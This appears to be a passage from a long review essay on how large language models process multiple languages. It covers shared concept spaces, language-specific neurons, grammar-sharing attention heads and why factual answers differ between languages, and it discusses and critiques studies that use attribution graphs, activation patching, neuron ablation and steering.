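To give the opposite of "small", a model has to combine an operation (finding an opposite), an operand ("small") and an output language. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The researchers broke the model's activity into features and drew an attribution graph for each prompt, a map of how the features contribute to one another and to the next word. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison notes that the same prompt in three languages gave similar circuits.

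Similar graphs could still come from three copies of one mechanism, one per language, so Anthropic also intervened separately on the features for the operation, the input word and the language. If the features for "opposite" are shared, replacing them with features for "synonym" should make the model answer with a word like "little", whichever language the prompt is in. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" should give "cold" or its equivalent in the prompt's language. Replacing the language features should change the language of the answer but keep its meaning.

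All three swaps worked well, according to a review of the paper by the blogger ht0324. The synonym swap needed about four times the normal activation in each language, which the reviewer takes as evidence that the features are multilingual. That seems right, as there is no obvious reason why three separate mechanisms should need the same increase.

Intervening at four times the normal level also raises a doubt, because the model may never reach such a state in ordinary use. Anthropic discusses this problem elsewhere in the same paper, in explaining how the model declines to answer questions about people it doesn't know. Those interventions also had to be strong, and the researchers infer that their features "capture only a part of the story". The swaps show that shared features can control the answer, but it is less certain how much of the normal computation runs through them.

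ht0324 notes that Claude 3.5 Haiku also had more language-neutral features than smaller models. Most other experiments in this area use models with fewer than ten billion parameters, so they may understate how much processing is shared across languages in larger models.

### One hub for languages, sums and pictures

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that the shared space extends beyond languages. They borrow the idea from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain combines meanings from sight, hearing and other senses. If they are right, the three-stage account, with a common space in the middle layers, would apply to arithmetic and images as well as Chinese sentences.

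Raw similarity between two hidden states is hard to interpret, so the team compares similarities. If a Chinese sentence and its English translation share a representation, then

sim(Chinese sentence, its English translation) > sim(Chinese sentence, an unrelated English sentence)

The test used 5,260 pairs of translated sentences in four models, two of them mainly English, one mainly Chinese and one (BLOOM) without a dominant language. In all four, translations were closer to each other than unrelated sentences were, most clearly in the middle layers. The logit lens showed no clear latent language in BLOOM's middle layers, yet translations still lay close together there, so a shared space doesn't have to resemble English or any other language.

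In arithmetic, the model's representation of "5+3" was closest to that of "five plus three". It was also closer to "two plus six" than to sums with a different value. Storing "5" near "five" could explain the first similarity but not the second, because "5+3" and "two plus six" have no numbers in common. The second similarity must therefore reflect something about the result.

Similarity does not show that the model uses the shared space, so the team also intervened with English while the model processed other kinds of input. They report that the output changed as predicted.

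How well such interventions carry over seems to depend on the languages. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) added a concept's direction to the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, which systematically shifted the probabilities of word pairs. However, the effects were limited and varied with the language pair and with how the tokenizer split the words.

### Sharing without English, and without translations

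In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested whether the shared space depends on a dominant language by training their own models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They varied the share of English from 90% to 20% and split the rest evenly among the other four languages. They also trained a model on equal parts of those four, without English. The main models were small, with 12 layers and about 178 million parameters, and all used a tokenizer the team had trained on equal amounts of the five languages.

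A cross-layer transcoder is related to the sparse autoencoder, but it uses features to predict what one component of each layer adds to the hidden state, rather than to rebuild the state itself. A feature found at one layer can contribute to the predictions for all later layers, so researchers can follow its influence through the network. Anthropic used this tool on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

For every feature, the team counted how often it was active in each language. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of the five languages in that count, the multilingual score is the entropy of the shares, scaled so that its maximum is 1:

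H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) / log 5

A feature active only in French scores 0, one equally active in French and German scores 0.43, and one equally active in all five languages scores 1.

Across the 12 layers, the average score started low, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. The pattern was the same for every mixture, including the one without English, where the score peaked at layers 5 and 6. A shared space therefore needs neither English nor any other dominant language. The training mixture still influenced its shape, since the other languages' features overlapped more with English ones as the share of English grew (from 77% to 84%). English-heavy data therefore seems to explain why shared concepts lean towards English.

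Harrasse and colleagues call the shared space a property of the architecture, but this claim goes further than their experiment, which mostly varied the data. Their only relevant comparison is with 4-layer models, in which all layers had similar scores. They suggest that the pattern emerges only above a minimum model size, but the 4-layer models were trained on simple children's stories instead of web text, which could also explain the difference.

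The score only measures when features are active. To test their effect, the team switched off the late features of one language and switched on those of another. This made the word in the new language much more likely, but they usually had to change more features or try several strengths to make it the most likely word.

The model did not perform equally well in all languages, even though they shared its middle layers. Even the balanced tokenizer often split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first few layers had to reassemble. When the team trained a model further on Arabic, German or Chinese alone, the late layers changed most. The weaknesses were therefore mostly in mapping text into the shared space and mapping from that space back to text.

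A shared concept space might also require translated text. Developers often add pairs of translated sentences to the training data, hoping the model will link the two languages. Leino and Tiedemann (2026), in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, trained four models with 1.4 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens, 80% English and 20% Finnish. Translated pairs made up 0%, 1%, 2% or 5% of the text. This is a demanding test because Finnish and English are very different.

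Cosine similarity, the simplest measure of a shared concept space, can mislead. In the middle layers, Finnish sentences were highly similar to their English translations, but also to random English sentences, because all the model's states lie in a narrow region. Translations still scored higher than random pairs, but this was also true in an untrained network. Names and other strings that look the same in both languages can produce such a gap without any learning.

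Leino and Tiedemann therefore also used projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis, which measures how closely patterns of variation match across 20,000 translated pairs, ignoring any linear transformation of one language's whole space. The score peaked at about 0.7 in all four models, well above the scores for the untrained network and for shuffled pairs. The amount of translated text made no visible difference.

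The researchers also had each model continue 200 short English stories while they added a direction that pushes the output towards Finnish. Another language model graded the results from 1 to 4. The continuations were in almost perfect Finnish, with fluency grades of about 3.7. Their grades for coherence with the English story were between 2.2 and 2.5, compared with about 2.9 to 3.0 when the models continued a Finnish version of the story without the intervention. The models kept a good part of the story when the language changed, but lost some of it. The model without translated pairs did about as well as those with 1% or 2%. The 5% model was slightly more coherent, but it was also more coherent without the intervention.

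Translated text may help models start sharing concepts across languages earlier in training. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the model trained with 5% translated pairs lost the least coherence when the language changed, and the model trained without pairs lost the most. By the end of training, this advantage had largely disappeared. Leino and Tiedemann can't rule out that ordinary web pages already contain enough stray translations to have the same effect, and they didn't test more than 5%.

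The EuroLLM results seem to suggest the opposite. In the last tenth of training, its developers added translations between many languages instead of mainly to and from English, and translation improved, especially for the languages with less text. But they also raised the share of high-quality text from 9% to 34%, so the added translations may not explain all of the improvement. Either way, the two results are compatible, because a model could build a shared space from separate texts and still need examples of translation to learn which Finnish word to choose for a shared concept.

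### Shared features that can't be exchanged

This evidence makes a shared concept space likely, but most of it concerns single words. Igor Bogdanov and Changcheng Huang tested longer reasoning in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They had five models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve school maths problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, which left 60 to 202 problems per model.

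At each selected layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder that describes every hidden state with 128 active features. For a German and a Chinese solution to the same problem, they found the features active in both, replaced their values in the Chinese run with those from the German run, and left everything else unchanged. If the rest of the network uses these features the same way in both languages, the model's prediction for the token after the reasoning should hardly change.

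| Model | Active features that two languages share | Swaps that changed the most likely next token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 18–63% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 17–36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 13–38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 9–18% |

The ranges cover the layers tested in each model. Gemma shared by far the most features, yet at one layer nearly two-thirds of the swaps changed its top prediction, partly because sharing more features meant replacing more values. Bogdanov and Huang therefore also divided the change in output probabilities by the number of features swapped. By that measure, Gemma's features were still no easier to exchange than Llama's.

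A small example shows how this can happen. Imagine a feature that stands for temperature, and suppose that a network's French processing uses it in Celsius and its English processing in Fahrenheit. For a cold, a mild and a hot day, the feature has these values:

| | Cold | Mild | Hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| English | 41 | 59 | 86 |

Suppose a model has a temperature feature that uses Celsius in French and Fahrenheit in English. The feature is active in both languages and its values are perfectly correlated, so the two languages would look identical under any measure that ignores scale and starting point. The model also works correctly in each language on its own. But if the French value for a hot day is copied into the English run, the later layers receive 30, which is below freezing in Fahrenheit.

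The same could happen in the paternity test story. A feature for disrespect towards one's parents might be active in both the English and Chinese runs but influence the verdict much more in one of them.

Bogdanov and Huang also trained a second kind of autoencoder, which they rewarded for using similar features to describe solutions to the same problem in different languages. Similarity between languages went up at nearly every layer. In the two Qwen models, the swaps also became less disruptive per feature at all 25 layers. In Gemma they became more disruptive at all 16, and in Llama and Phi-3-mini they became less disruptive at only 14 of 37. The language models themselves had not changed, so part of the similarity that an autoencoder finds depends on how researchers train it.

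Some of the shared features also had little to do with the maths. The most consistent ones included features for the end of a sentence and for the phrase that introduces an answer. In 25 of 28 comparisons, values from the same problem in another language disturbed the output less than unrelated or scrambled values, as expected. In one check on Gemma, however, values from a different problem disturbed it slightly less.

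However, the test probably overstates how different the languages are. The researchers matched positions by counting tokens back from the end of each solution, but 50 tokens of German and 50 tokens of Chinese don't cover the same amount of reasoning, so a swap may insert a value from a different step. They also checked only the top prediction for the next token and did not let the models continue to see whether the final answer changed. Most importantly, each model wrote only one solution per problem in each language, so the same-language comparison could only pair a solution with itself. A better baseline would swap values between two different German solutions to the same problem. If that changed the next token as often as swapping between German and Chinese, the cause would be the wording or the order of the steps, not the language.

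## Which parts of the processing belong to one language?

Even a model that shares most of its processing between languages has to read Chinese characters and put the right endings on French verbs, so some of its components should matter more for one language than for others. Most researchers look for these components among the model's neurons. Each layer first gathers information from earlier tokens (the attention step) and then runs the result through thousands of neurons. Each neuron uses the hidden state to compute a single number, its activation, which determines how strongly the neuron pushes the hidden state in a particular direction. The largest Llama-2 model has about 2.29 million neurons.

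A language-specific neuron can mean a neuron that is active mainly in one language, or one that is necessary mainly for processing that language. These definitions identify different neurons.

### Counting when a neuron is active

In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) fed Llama-2 and other models 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each of up to seven languages. They counted a neuron as active on a token if its activation was above zero.

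Suppose a neuron is active on 60% of French tokens, 3% of English ones and 3% of Chinese ones. Dividing each figure by their sum (66%) gives shares of 0.909, 0.0455 and 0.0455. The entropy of these shares is

−(0.909 ln 0.909 + 0.0455 ln 0.0455 + 0.0455 ln 0.0455) ≈ 0.37 nats

If the neuron were equally active in all three languages, the entropy would be ln 3, or about 1.10 nats, the highest possible value. (A nat is a unit like a bit, but based on the natural logarithm.) Tang and colleagues call this measure language activation probability entropy (LAPE) and select the 1% of neurons with the lowest values.

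Entropy doesn't measure how active a neuron is overall. A neuron active on 0.6%, 0.03% and 0.03% of tokens would also get 0.37 nats, although it is almost never active. The team therefore selects only neurons that are often active in at least one language. In the largest Llama-2, the cut-off is 51.5% of tokens, so the neuron in the earlier example would pass.

This left about 23,000 neurons in that model. English had only 836 of them, and each of the other six languages had between 5,000 and 6,200. Those figures add up to about 34,500, more than the total, because many neurons count for more than one language. About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, probably because the two languages share characters.

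### What happens without them

Tang and colleagues tested whether the model uses these neurons by setting the neurons' activations to zero. When they did this to the neurons for one language, Llama-2 became much worse at predicting text in that language, but its predictions in most other languages hardly changed. The exceptions were pairs of related languages, such as French and Spanish, as well as Chinese and Japanese.

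In one example, the model was asked to describe, in simplified Chinese, reaching the summit of Mount Everest. Without its Chinese neurons, it switched to traditional characters, inserted a whole English sentence and wrote the mountain's name as "珠my朗ma峰". It still described a climber who felt excited at the top. Although this is a single example, the meaning seems to have survived the errors in script and wording, as one would expect if many of these neurons help with lexicalisation.

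The effects were less selective when GPT-4 graded the model's written answers from 1 to 10. Zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the grade for Spanish answers from 3.5 to 2.0, but it lowered the grade for French answers slightly more, from 4.2 to 2.6. That could be because Spanish and French are related, but Spanish and Vietnamese are not, and zeroing the Vietnamese neurons lowered the grades for both languages by about one point. Zeroing random neurons made little difference, so the selected neurons do matter for writing, but not only in the language they are labeled with.

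The team also raised the activation of a language's neurons to its usual level for that language. This increased the share of Indonesian questions that Llama-2 answered in Indonesian from 40% to 99%, with answers of about the same quality. With the Spanish neurons off and the Chinese ones on, the model answered a Spanish question about time management in fluent Chinese, except for the first word, "Time". Adjusting a small share of the neurons can therefore change the language of an answer and leave much of its content intact.

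### Neurons that matter to the answer

A neuron can be active in Vietnamese without the model needing it for Vietnamese. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) therefore selects neurons by how much they contribute to the model's output. It traces the score of the model's prediction back through the network. At each layer, it divides the score among the units that contributed to it, keeping the total the same. This gives each neuron a relevance value for each text.

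For each language, they then look for neurons whose relevance has a high kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of (R − μ)⁴ ÷ σ⁴

Here R is the neuron's relevance for one text, μ is its average over all texts and σ is the standard deviation. Kurtosis is high when a few texts produce extreme values. A neuron with a relevance of 1 for one text in a hundred and 0 for the rest has a kurtosis of 98, while one with a relevance of 1 for half of the texts and 0 for the other half has a kurtosis of 1. The method therefore ranks neurons that are very important for occasional texts above neurons that are steadily useful, which is odd if the aim is to find what a language constantly depends on.

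Le and Li then zeroed each set of neurons in the smallest Llama-2 and tested the model on multiple-choice questions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Neurons set to zero | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| English set | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Chinese set | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 |
| Vietnamese set | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 |
| Random set, as large as the Chinese one | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 |

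Each question has four options, so guessing gives about 25%. Without the Vietnamese set, the model does no better than chance in Vietnamese, but it also loses about half of its margin over chance in English and two-thirds in Chinese. Removing the English set lowers the English score only slightly more. The Chinese set fails this test, because removing it harms Chinese less than removing random neurons does.

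Le and Li describe the neurons as "language-selective but non-exclusive". That description fits Vietnamese, especially in the chat version of the same model, where zeroing the same Vietnamese neurons lowered scores by 12 points in Vietnamese, 3 in English and 2 in Chinese. For written answers from the original model, the pattern was nearly the opposite. Zeroing the Chinese set affected Chinese the most, and zeroing the Vietnamese set hurt English far more than Vietnamese. Perhaps a model needs different neurons to understand a language and to write it. But the original model's answers were poor even with all its neurons, with average grades between 1.9 and 3.2 out of 10, so the grades may be too noisy to tell.

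In the same multiple-choice tests, zeroing LAPE neurons never changed a score by more than about one point. A neuron can evidently be active in a language without being needed to answer questions in it. The neurons most needed for answering tended to be used in several languages.

### One language or a group

LAPE has another weakness, which is that it only records whether an activation is above zero. A neuron might have clearly different activations for English and French, but if both are positive, LAPE treats them alike. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full range of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages. If pₖ(v) is the distribution of its activation v in language k, then

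overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no values in common. For each neuron, the method divides seven languages into two groups so that the distributions of languages in different groups overlap as little as possible. The smaller group contains the languages that the neuron distinguishes from the rest. The neuron is a single-language neuron if that group has one member and a multi-language neuron if the group has more.

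The study also changed the intervention, setting each neuron to its average activation in the other languages instead of to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, LAPE found 61 English neurons, and changing them had no measurable effect. The new method found 188 English neurons, and setting them to their averages for the other languages raised the model's loss on English text by 1.47 per token. The correct next token therefore typically had less than a quarter of its earlier probability. Setting the same 188 neurons to zero had almost no effect.

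This is because most of these neurons are near zero or slightly negative on English text and clearly positive on text in other languages, so zero is a normal value for English. One could also call them "not English" neurons. LAPE misses them because a neuron that is equally active in six languages and silent in the seventh has an entropy of 1.79 nats, close to the maximum of 1.95.

The negative English neurons also affected which language the model wrote in. Changing them alone made the model switch from English to another language in 75% of cases, compared with 15% for the positive ones. The positive ones worked better for switching the model into English (96% compared with 71%). Tang and colleagues had suggested that English has few neurons because a model dominated by English needs fewer for it. The new results suggest that their method missed part of what distinguishes English from other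 languages.

LAPE assigned 715 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B to Chinese, but a newer method found only 27 specific to Chinese, and changing those had no effect. Of the neurons it linked to Chinese, 93% were shared with other languages, most often Japanese. Changing the 232 neurons shared by Chinese and Japanese raised the loss by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The languages' shared characters are a simpler explanation for this group than East Asian culture. By contrast, the neurons linked to French, Spanish, Indonesian and Vietnamese were mostly specific to one language.

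As a check, the researchers changed random neurons in the same layers by the same amount, and this had about 1% of the effect. The damage therefore came from the choice of neurons, not from the size of the change.

Even these well-chosen neurons don't hold most of what the model needs to understand a language. Changing the single-language neurons reduced accuracy on a reading test in that language by 4.9 points on average, from 47%, and left accuracy in the other languages unchanged. Guessing gives 25%, so the model kept almost four-fifths of its margin over chance. The average drop was this small partly because the set of Chinese neurons was nearly empty.

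The number of neurons that seem to serve a single language also depends on which languages a study includes. A neuron that looks specific to Spanish among these seven languages might also serve Portuguese and Italian. *CLaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for steering models into a chosen language, covers 32 languages, and the LAPE neurons it finds overlap substantially within language families. If researchers tested more languages from each family, some neurons now classed as single-language would probably turn out to serve several related languages.

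### At the bottom, at the top, or only near the top

Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons mostly at the two ends of the network. In the largest Llama-2, the second layer has about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each, and the last four layers have more than 1,000 each. The hidden states for translations of the same text are most similar in the middle layers. They take this as support for the three-stage picture, in which the middle layers use a space shared across languages.

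*CLaS-Bench* applied LAPE to the 32-layer chat version of Llama-3.1-8B and found the neurons mainly in layers 24 to 28, with a sharp rise from layer 16. Tang and colleagues also found a cluster in the bottom layers, but their counts show that it depends on the model. In the smallest Llama-2, 26% of the neurons they list are in the first two layers and 51% are in the last ten. In BLOOM, a model of similar size with a much more balanced mix of training languages, the first two layers have none and the last ten have 99%. (These shares count a neuron once for every language it serves.) All of these models have many language-specific neurons in their later layers.

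The difference may come from the tokenizer. Llama-2's first layers may need extra neurons to reassemble words that the tokenizer split, much as early layers did with Arabic in Harrasse and colleagues' models. Neither Tang and colleagues nor *CLaS-Bench* tested this explanation.

The location of these neurons is also a poor guide to which layers contain information about the language. *CLaS-Bench* trained simple probes on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B, and the probes identified the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onwards. Layer 14 is less than halfway through the network, and about ten layers before the point where the neurons are most concentrated.

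Both findings can be true because a probe can combine many weak signals. For example, if 10,000 neurons were each active on 52% of Chinese tokens and 48% of English ones, LAPE would select none of them, since they are almost equally active in both languages. But on average, 400 more of them would be active on a Chinese token than on an English one. If the neurons vary independently, the number active on a token in either language has a standard deviation of about 50, so a probe could identify the language from that number almost every time.

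*CLaS-Bench* also tested whether this information can affect the output by steering the model with the difference between two languages' average hidden states. At early layers, a weak push was enough to make the model answer in the target language and still address the question. Around layer 20, the push had to be about five times as strong. *CLaS-Bench* interprets this as evidence that later layers store language more separably, since strong pushes there did less harm to the text. However, hidden states usually grow in magnitude with depth, so a push of the same size is relatively weaker in later layers.

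Across the 32 languages, this single direction scored an average of 84.5 out of 100 for giving a relevant answer in the right language. LAPE neurons scored 80.1, and asking for the language in the prompt scored about 67. In one example, the model didn't follow the instruction "Respond in English" after a Russian question, but the steering vector made it answer in English. For languages such as Maltese and Tibetan, steering did much worse than prompting, so a direction probably can't make up for a model's poor knowledge of a language.

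Late layers can nevertheless control the output language on their own. In *LINGUAMAP*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen-3-32B on exam questions in several languages. When the instructions were in English and the question was not, the model replied in the question's language only 8% of the time. It still got 60% of the answers right, compared with 52% when the whole prompt was in the question's language. After the team retrained only the last few layers, which hold 3–5% of the model's parameters, it replied in the intended language more than 98% of the time, and retraining the whole model did no better.

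This fits the late-output hypothesis as far as word choice goes. However, when a model reads the Chinese version of the paternity test story, its middle layers could contain the information that the text is Chinese while the model is still working out who is in the wrong. The hypothesis therefore can't rely on that information being absent.

### Grammar that several languages share

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) reported that language models share representations of grammatical concepts even across languages with very different structures. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026) studied when this sharing occurs, using verbs whose form changes with their subject.

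They gave models from five families prompts such as "Conjugation of the verb speak in present tense: she", which should continue with "speaks". With "I" instead of "she", the right form is "speak". They then used activation patching, but on a single attention head at a time. An attention head is one of several parallel units in a layer's attention step, each of which collects information from earlier tokens. The team copied a head's output from the "she" run into the "I" run and measured how far this restored the preference for "speaks":

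recovery = (gap after the patch − gap in the "I" run) ÷ (gap in the "she" run − gap in the "I" run)

The gap is the score of "speaks" minus the score of "speak". If the gap is 4 in the "she" run and −2 in the "I" run, and patching one head raises it from −2 to 1, then that head recovers half the difference between the runs. Repeating this for every head maps the heads that matter for agreement in that language. The team made these maps for 29 languages and compared them within each model.

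Languages whose verbs change with the subject had similar maps, even when they were not closely related. The maps for Chinese and other languages without such changes were much less similar. English verbs change only after "he", "she" or "it", and in exactly those cases the English map became more like the maps of languages with richer verb endings. The models therefore seem to reuse the same heads when languages require the same operation, rather than having a fixed set of heads for each language.

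The shared heads also attended to similar parts of the text. In languages whose verbs change form, about 29% of the attention from the most important heads went to the pronoun, compared with 18% in the other languages. For heads that ranked highly in two languages, the attention profiles had an average similarity of 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the profiles distinguish only three targets (the pronoun, the verb's basic form and everything else), and most attention goes to the last of these in any language.

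The study has other limits. The prompts ask directly for a conjugation, and the model may handle agreement differently in ordinary sentences. The researchers also kept only the cases that a model got right and left out the neurons, which may be the language-specific part that turns "third person singular" into an "s". Still, patching is an intervention, so the similar maps show similar causal effects, not just similar activity. They also show that sharing can depend on the task, so researchers have to test it separately for each ability rather than assume it holds for the whole model.

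### Parameters that every language needs

If models reuse components when different languages require the same processing, some components should be necessary for all languages. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* reports a very small set of such parameters. Switching them off made the models much worse in every language. The study also divides language-related neurons into shared neurons, active in several languages, and exclusive neurons, active in only one. As developers improved their models, shared neurons became more important and made up a larger proportion of the language-related neurons, while exclusive neurons became less influential.

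This trend, like the comparison of Claude 3.5 Haiku with smaller models, suggests that studies of older models such as Llama-2 may overstate how much of the processing in today's models is specific to one language.

The study interprets the shared set as the basis of "abstract thought" that is independent of any language. The damage alone doesn't establish this, because any network is likely to have some parameters that it needs to produce sensible text at all. Losing them would ruin every language equally, whether or not they were used for reasoning. The interpretation would be more convincing if switching off the set harmed reasoning in all languages but left simpler abilities, such as copying a sentence, mostly intact.

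Even if the shared core grew, a model would not necessarily give the same answers in every language. A shared neuron can have different effects in different languages, as can the shared features that Bogdanov and Huang swapped.

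## Why do factual answers still differ between languages?

A model can share much of its processing between languages and still answer the same question differently depending on the language. This is easiest to study with factual questions, because they have correct answers. If a model names the wrong capital of Canada in Chinese, researchers can check whether its earlier layers represented the correct answer, Ottawa.

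Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that they often fail to give a fact in one language that they can give in another (*Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*). *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) reports that as models have improved, these inconsistencies have shifted to harder tasks and rarer facts. Some of the inconsistency is random, since answers vary more from run to run in languages with less training text.

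There are two main explanations. The model may retrieve the fact in a form its languages share but fail to express it in the target language, which is the late-output hypothesis applied to facts. Alternatively, it may store the fact separately for each language, or retrieve it through a process that works in one language but not another, so in some languages it never retrieves the right answer.

### "Ottawa" in the middle, "Toronto" at the end

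In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) traced wrong answers through the layers of the smallest Llama-2 and a BLOOM model with 560 million parameters. They used 2,619 facts, in 12 languages for Llama-2 and seven for BLOOM. Every prompt ended with the equivalent of "The answer is:", so they could read the hidden state at the same point in each language.

One of their prompts asks in Chinese for the capital of Canada. To see what the hidden states represent at each layer, the team compared them between languages for three kinds of pairs: the same question, the same question about another country (the capital of Spain), and an unrelated question (the official language of Spain). In Llama-2, the unrelated questions become less similar at around layer 9, so from there the state reflects what kind of fact the prompt asks for. From layer 12, the questions about the capitals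 of Canada and Spain also become less similar, so the state contains something about the particular answer. The same question in two languages stays similar until layer 28. The logit lens gives "Ottawa" in the middle layers, but after the languages separate, the model answers 多伦多 (Toronto).

On average, when the model answers wrongly, the correct answer still rises in the model's ranking through the middle layers, as it does when the model answers correctly. The wrong answer overtakes it only near the final layer. In BLOOM, the languages separate at layer 19.

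However, an average rank doesn't show how many errors arise this way, because an answer can rise in rank without ever reaching first place. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2025) counted these errors in Llama-3.2-3B, which answered 21.3% of questions correctly across Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 21.7% of the errors, the correct answer ranked first in English around layer 21, but the model failed to convert it into the language of the question. In the other 78.3%, the correct answer never ranked first in either language.

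The two studies selected their errors differently. Wang and colleagues looked at questions that the model answers correctly in English, while Lu and colleagues counted every wrong answer, including those on facts the model doesn't know in English either. The logit lens would also miss a correct answer whose hidden state isn't close to the English word. Late failures could therefore make up more than a fifth of the errors on facts that a model knows in English, but the count is hard to reconcile with the idea that late failures explain nearly all of those errors.

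### The language arrives before the answer

In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find out when the output language enters factual recall in three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. They copied the last token's hidden state from an English run into a run in another language.

For example, when a model's internal state was copied from the English prompt "France's capital is" into the Spanish prompt "La capital de Alemania es" (the capital of Germany is), the common result was "Berlin", in its English spelling. The copied state carried something like an instruction to name the capital in English, and the later layers applied it to Germany. If the model had retrieved the answer before choosing the language, copying the state at some layer should have produced "París", the Spanish name for Paris, but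 this seldom happened.

In another test, the team copied the state from "France's capital is" into a Spanish prompt asking for the official language of France. At some middle layers, XGLM and EuroLLM then answered "París", so the state contained the relation (capital of) but not yet the output language. These two models therefore represent the relation first, then the output language, then the answer. Llama-2 also represented the output language before the concept in the translation task. The new finding is that the last token holds only the relation at an earlier step. In mT5, the relation and output language appear at about the same time.

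These results support the view that the models share a good deal of processing between languages. An English instruction works on the Spanish word "Alemania", so the models must represent Germany in a way that both languages can use. But the models look up the answer after the language is set. A wrong answer in Chinese could therefore come from a lookup that works differently in Chinese, rather than from the last layers changing a correct answer into a wrong one.

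That seems to conflict with the "Ottawa" in Llama-2's middle layers. But Llama-2 was trained mostly on English, while the other three models were trained on a broader mixture of languages. An internal state that looks English can also already encode the output language. Fierro and colleagues also kept only the facts that a model answered correctly (for XGLM, 1,812 in English and six in Japanese), so their results describe how recall works when it succeeds.

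### Repairs near the end and near the start

A successful repair is better evidence of where a fault lies than a correct word in the middle layers. If the last layers spoil a correct answer, then bypassing them should restore it. Wang and colleagues tried this in Llama-2 by replacing everything after layer 30 with a single linear step,

final state ≈ W h₃₀ + b

where h₃₀ is the hidden state at layer 30. They fitted the matrix W and the vector b separately for each language, on 25 correctly answered questions per relation. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1%. In BLOOM, a shortcut from layer 21 raised it from 43.2% to 51.7%. Ordinary further training on equally few examples hardly helped Llama-2 and made BLOOM worse.

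The shortcut therefore removed about one error in six or seven. A better shortcut might remove more, but this result leaves most errors unexplained. The shortcut might also work without recovering anything from the middle layers. A question about continents has only a handful of possible answers, so a map fitted on correct answers could raise accuracy just by favouring the likely ones. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) compares a related linear repair with simply recalibrating the output, to clarify what such a gain in accuracy changes. In its own task of matching names across scripts, it found strong sensitivity in the middle layers.

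Lu and colleagues tested two repairs at different depths of Llama-3.2-3B. The model answered only 21% of the factual questions correctly, but it could translate 56% of the answers when asked to. One repair took the average difference between the model's hidden states on translation prompts and on factual prompts, and added this vector at layer 21. When the right English answer was present in the middle layers, the model then converted it correctly 67.7% of the time, up from 39.6%. The vector is the same for every question and language, so it can't have supplied any facts, and the errors it fixed must have come from lexicalisation.

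The second repair is meant to help the model start the lookup, which it apparently often failed to do for non-English questions. By layer 16, the relation ("religion", for example) was the top word at the last token in 43% of English prompts, compared with 33% in the other languages. Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states from prompts with five worked examples and added twice that average at layer 3. The right English answer then appeared in the middle layers more often, and more of the final answers were correct. With both repairs, accuracy rose by 19 points on average and by almost 38 points in the weakest language.

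This is the clearest evidence that both faults can occur in one model. The early repair also shows that some of the answers that never came up were already in the network. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) supports this, because trying several languages recovered facts that a model had missed in one. But the early repair gives little evidence about whether the languages share a single stored fact, because it could have helped each language reach its own copy.

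Training can also strengthen the late step. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that retrieves "London" for a Spanish question but fails to produce "Londres". After reinforcement learning, the Spanish form overtakes the English one in the later layers.

### The same answer from two copies

A model that correctly gives Alan Turing's birthplace in English and Russian might store the fact once or separately for each language. To distinguish these cases, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, changed a model's parameters so that it gave a false answer in one language, then asked the same question in another. If both languages use the same stored fact, the false answer should appear in both.

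They measured two things for each pair of languages A and B:

consistency = facts known in both A and B ÷ facts known in A

sharing = edits made in A that also appear in B ÷ edits that succeeded in A

The study used about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and several models with 7 billion parameters, and edited 500 known facts per language. In BLOOM, the most multilingual of the models, consistency between languages with different scripts averaged 36%, but sharing averaged only 8.4%. The averages for languages with the same script in Mistral were 55% and 38%. Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian shared more edits with each other than with Latin-script languages, even though their answers agreed more often with those in Latin-script languages. Agreement between answers is therefore a poor guide to how much knowledge two languages share within a model.

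The separation limits how many facts a model can give correctly in any one language. On average, the models gave 42.5% of the facts correctly in at least one language, but only 27.6% in their best single language.

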